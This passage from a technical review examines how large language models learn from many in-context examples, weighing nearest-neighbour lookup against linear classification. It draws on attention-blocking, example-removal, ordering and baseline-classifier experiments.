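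Further gradient steps and corrections for correlated features require the examples to interact. But with blocks of 50, an example can attend to as many as 199 others, which may be enough to approximate these corrections. The experiment is therefore evidence against methods that need long-range connections between examples, but linear classification does not necessarily need them.

The results with very small blocks are also hard to explain as lookup. Label tokens carry each example's information to the query, so encoding each example separately should be enough for literal lookup. With blocks of fewer than 10 examples, however, accuracy was close to zero. Even blocks of 50 worked badly with no connections between blocks. The table gives the accuracy of the 80,000-token Llama 2 model on Banking-77 with 500 examples.

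| What an example can attend to outside its own block of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.72% |
| The previous block | 51.16% |
| The first block | 62.15% |
| The first block and the previous block | 75.12% |
| The first block and the two previous blocks | 77.51% |
| Every earlier example | 80.04% |

Part of this drop may be a malfunction caused by blocking attention to the first tokens of the prompt. Language models tend to direct spare attention to these tokens, called an attention sink, and can behave erratically when they can't attend to them. That would explain why restoring access to the first block helps so much. But the first block also contains 50 labelled examples, which could account for the extra accuracy instead. Putting neutral text in the first block would separate the two explanations.

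Sorting 1,169 examples from Clinic-150 by label also reduced the accuracy of a 32,000-token version of Llama 2 by 25.7 points. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the model encodes an example better when examples with other labels are nearby. Contrasting labels sounds more like fitting a boundary than like lookup, but sorting would not affect kNN or the usual linear classifiers. A bias toward recent examples, which Gao and Gao found in smaller prompts, might also explain the loss, since a sorted list ends with a run of a single label. If so, most of the model's wrong answers should be among the last few labels in the list.

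In another experiment, the examples included the queries, with their correct labels. Given 100 or more examples, the Llama 2 models labelled about 98% of these queries correctly. This roughly fits both methods, since 1-NN would label them all correctly and a linear classifier with enough features would label nearly all of its own examples correctly. Unlike Lyu and colleagues' test of copying, this experiment included no wrong labels, so we can't tell from it whether the models copied the label or recognised the right one.

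### Removing the most similar examples

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, object that the attention experiment covered only classification. They took a different approach and removed examples from the prompt, using a wider range of tasks. For each query, they made one prompt without the 10% of examples most similar to it and another without the 10% least similar, again measuring similarity with BM25. They then calculated

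$$\text{ratio}=\frac17\sum_{l}\frac{\text{score at length } l \text{ without the least similar}}{\text{score at length } l \text{ without the most similar}},$$

where the seven lengths $l$ double from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. If a model scores 80% without the least similar examples and 60% without the most similar ones, the ratio at that length is 1.33. A ratio of 1 means that it makes no difference which group is missing.

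Across six models, the ratio was high for classifying banking questions, requests to a digital assistant and types of question, and somewhat lower for classifying the relationships between people in a dialogue. It was also high for one reasoning task that was much like classification, in which the model had to name the shape drawn by a piece of code. The ratio was close to 1 for mathematics, summarisation and most other reasoning tasks. Zou and colleagues call the high-ratio group similar-sample learning and the other group all-sample learning.

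A closer analysis covered two classification datasets with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B. As prompts grew longer, both models did almost as well with only the most similar 10% of examples as with the full set. Removing that 10% reduced accuracy at every length.

This is good evidence that the models depend on a relevant subset of the examples, but the subset is not small. A 64,000-token Banking-77 prompt holds roughly 2,700 examples, so 10% is about 270. Each label has only about 35 examples on average, so removing the 270 most similar to the query could remove every example with the correct label. The prototype rule would then fail as badly as kNN. The other 2,430 examples may also add little to a linear classifier's answer, because most of them have labels that are implausible for the query.

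To check whether missing labels explained the result, Zou and colleagues replaced the examples most similar to the query with the least similar ones that had the same labels. The ratio was still higher for classification than for other tasks, but replacing the examples did less harm than removing them. So the models seem to use similarity as well as the labels. This control does not isolate lookup, however. Replacing a class's nearest members with its most distant ones also moves the class average away from the query, so a prototype classifier would lose some accuracy too. The size of that loss would depend on how widely the class is spread.

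### Why a ratio near 1 does not show a linear fit

A ratio near 1 can mean that the examples do not matter. If a model scores 60% on science questions whatever examples are in its prompt, the ratio is $60/60=1$. Zou and colleagues checked for this by filling long prompts either with new examples or with repeats of the same few. On two sets of school science questions, a set of graduate-level science questions and a word-sorting task, new examples were no better than repeats. These tasks gave the models almost nothing to learn, so the results on them are not evidence for any kind of learning.

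New examples did help with mathematics and summarisation, so the models must have been learning something from them. But writing a solution or a summary is not a choice between two sides of a boundary. A model might learn how long a summary should be or how to set out a proof without becoming a linear classifier.

The ratio also depends on the similarity measure. BM25 compares words, but two mathematics problems that need the same method may share few words, so even a model that always used the most relevant problem could have a ratio near 1. The ratio could also be near 1 in a large prompt with many good neighbours, because removing the closest would leave others nearly as close.

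In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with up to 128 worked solutions per prompt. They measured similarity with a language model's embeddings of the questions and averaged results over five Llama and Qwen models. On Banking-77, the most similar examples consistently worked better than the least similar. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, the most similar examples worked worse than the least similar ones or an unselected set.

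This is probably because similar questions can need different methods. In one of the paper's examples, the query asks for a length in a right-angled triangle with a line drawn from the right angle to the longest side. The retrieved problem is also about right-angled triangles, but its solution relies on 60-degree angles and does not work for the query. For lookup to help with such problems, the model would have to compare methods, but it may not know which method the query needs until it has nearly solved it.

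*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports a much larger drop, from 68.10% to 26.50%, when retrieved examples replaced random ones. The paper attributes the drop partly to length, because the retrieved examples came from harder problems with longer solutions. The figure therefore does not measure the effect of similarity alone.

Chung and colleagues found that reordering the examples in a long prompt at random changed accuracy little on classification tasks, but on reasoning tasks accuracy varied more between orders as they added worked solutions. None of the candidate classifiers would become more sensitive to order with more examples.

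### Choosing examples for long prompts

If a model can find the relevant examples itself, there should be less need to choose them in advance. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing 64 examples for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. Across the three models and 18 datasets, the examples most similar to the query were significantly better than random ones in only 5 of 54 comparisons, and a few of those could be due to chance.

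Choosing a varied set did slightly better. This method groups the available examples into 64 clusters and takes the most central example of each. On classification, it significantly outperformed random selection in 6 of 15 comparisons, while choosing similar examples did so in 3. A fixed, varied set would suit a model that fits one boundary to all the examples, but it would also suit lookup, because even coverage means that no query is very far from an example.

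Baek and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Bertsch and colleagues to longer context windows, but that can't be the whole explanation. A prompt with 64 short banking questions takes up fewer than 2,000 tokens and would fit even in the original Llama 2. Baek and colleagues also used more capable models and included translation, summarisation and reasoning tasks. As in the earlier results, similar examples helped when prompts were very short, and the advantage faded as prompts grew.

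Their experiment with wrong answers is more relevant to the choice between classifiers. They replaced some examples' outputs with those of other examples and found that performance hardly changed as long as fewer than a quarter were wrong. A 1-NN classifier should lose about a fifth of its correct answers when a fifth of the examples have wrong labels, so the models were probably not copying a single neighbour. A vote among several neighbours, a class average or prior knowledge could each explain this robustness, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

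These comparisons all used models well behind the best of late 2026. Chung and colleagues included the newer GPT-5.2, but only to test the effect of the order of worked solutions, not to compare similar and dissimilar examples in classification.

### Many examples against simple baselines

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) reduces the problem of prior knowledge by using artificial strings, mazes and sequences of operations. Four models, including GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B, labelled new cases after seeing up to 100 examples. Average accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 examples. As the number of examples grew, the differences between models narrowed, and accuracy with instructions made of random words came close to accuracy with meaningful instructions, so the models were evidently relying more on the examples.

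On five of the nine tasks, the paper compares the models with the best of three ordinary classifiers: kNN, a decision tree and a small neural network. The table's second column gives the language models' average accuracy with the prompt that worked best overall.

| Task | Language models, average | Best single language model | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 90% | 95% (neural network) |
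| Does the string contain a given pattern? | 94% | 96% | 87% (kNN) |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 61% | 77% | 72% (kNN) |
| Do these operations on a stack give this result? | 73% | 92% | 72% (kNN) |
| Is a vending machine's final balance right? | 81% | 94% | 84% (decision tree) |

The ordinary classifiers had 2,000 training examples, at least twenty times as many as the language models had in their prompts, so the comparison does not show which method learns more from the same data. It also includes no linear classifier, and it compares accuracy rather than individual answers.

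Counting zeros is the most revealing of these tasks, because neither nearest-neighbour lookup nor linear classification can do it using the raw digits. Changing any one digit changes the correct answer, so the strings that differ least from the query have the opposite label, and no weighted sum of the digits separates the classes. The language models still averaged 80%. But they may have been following a rule stated in the prompt, because the best results came with instructions that a model had written and refined on separate examples. The best prompt for pattern matching also included a formal description of the strings to accept.

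One maze task avoids this problem. The models had to decide whether a series of moves joined two parts of a path, and they averaged 77% accuracy with 100 examples and no description of the task. They must have inferred what to do from the examples, but de Wynter didn't run an ordinary classifier on the mazes, so we can't compare the models' answers with a classifier's.
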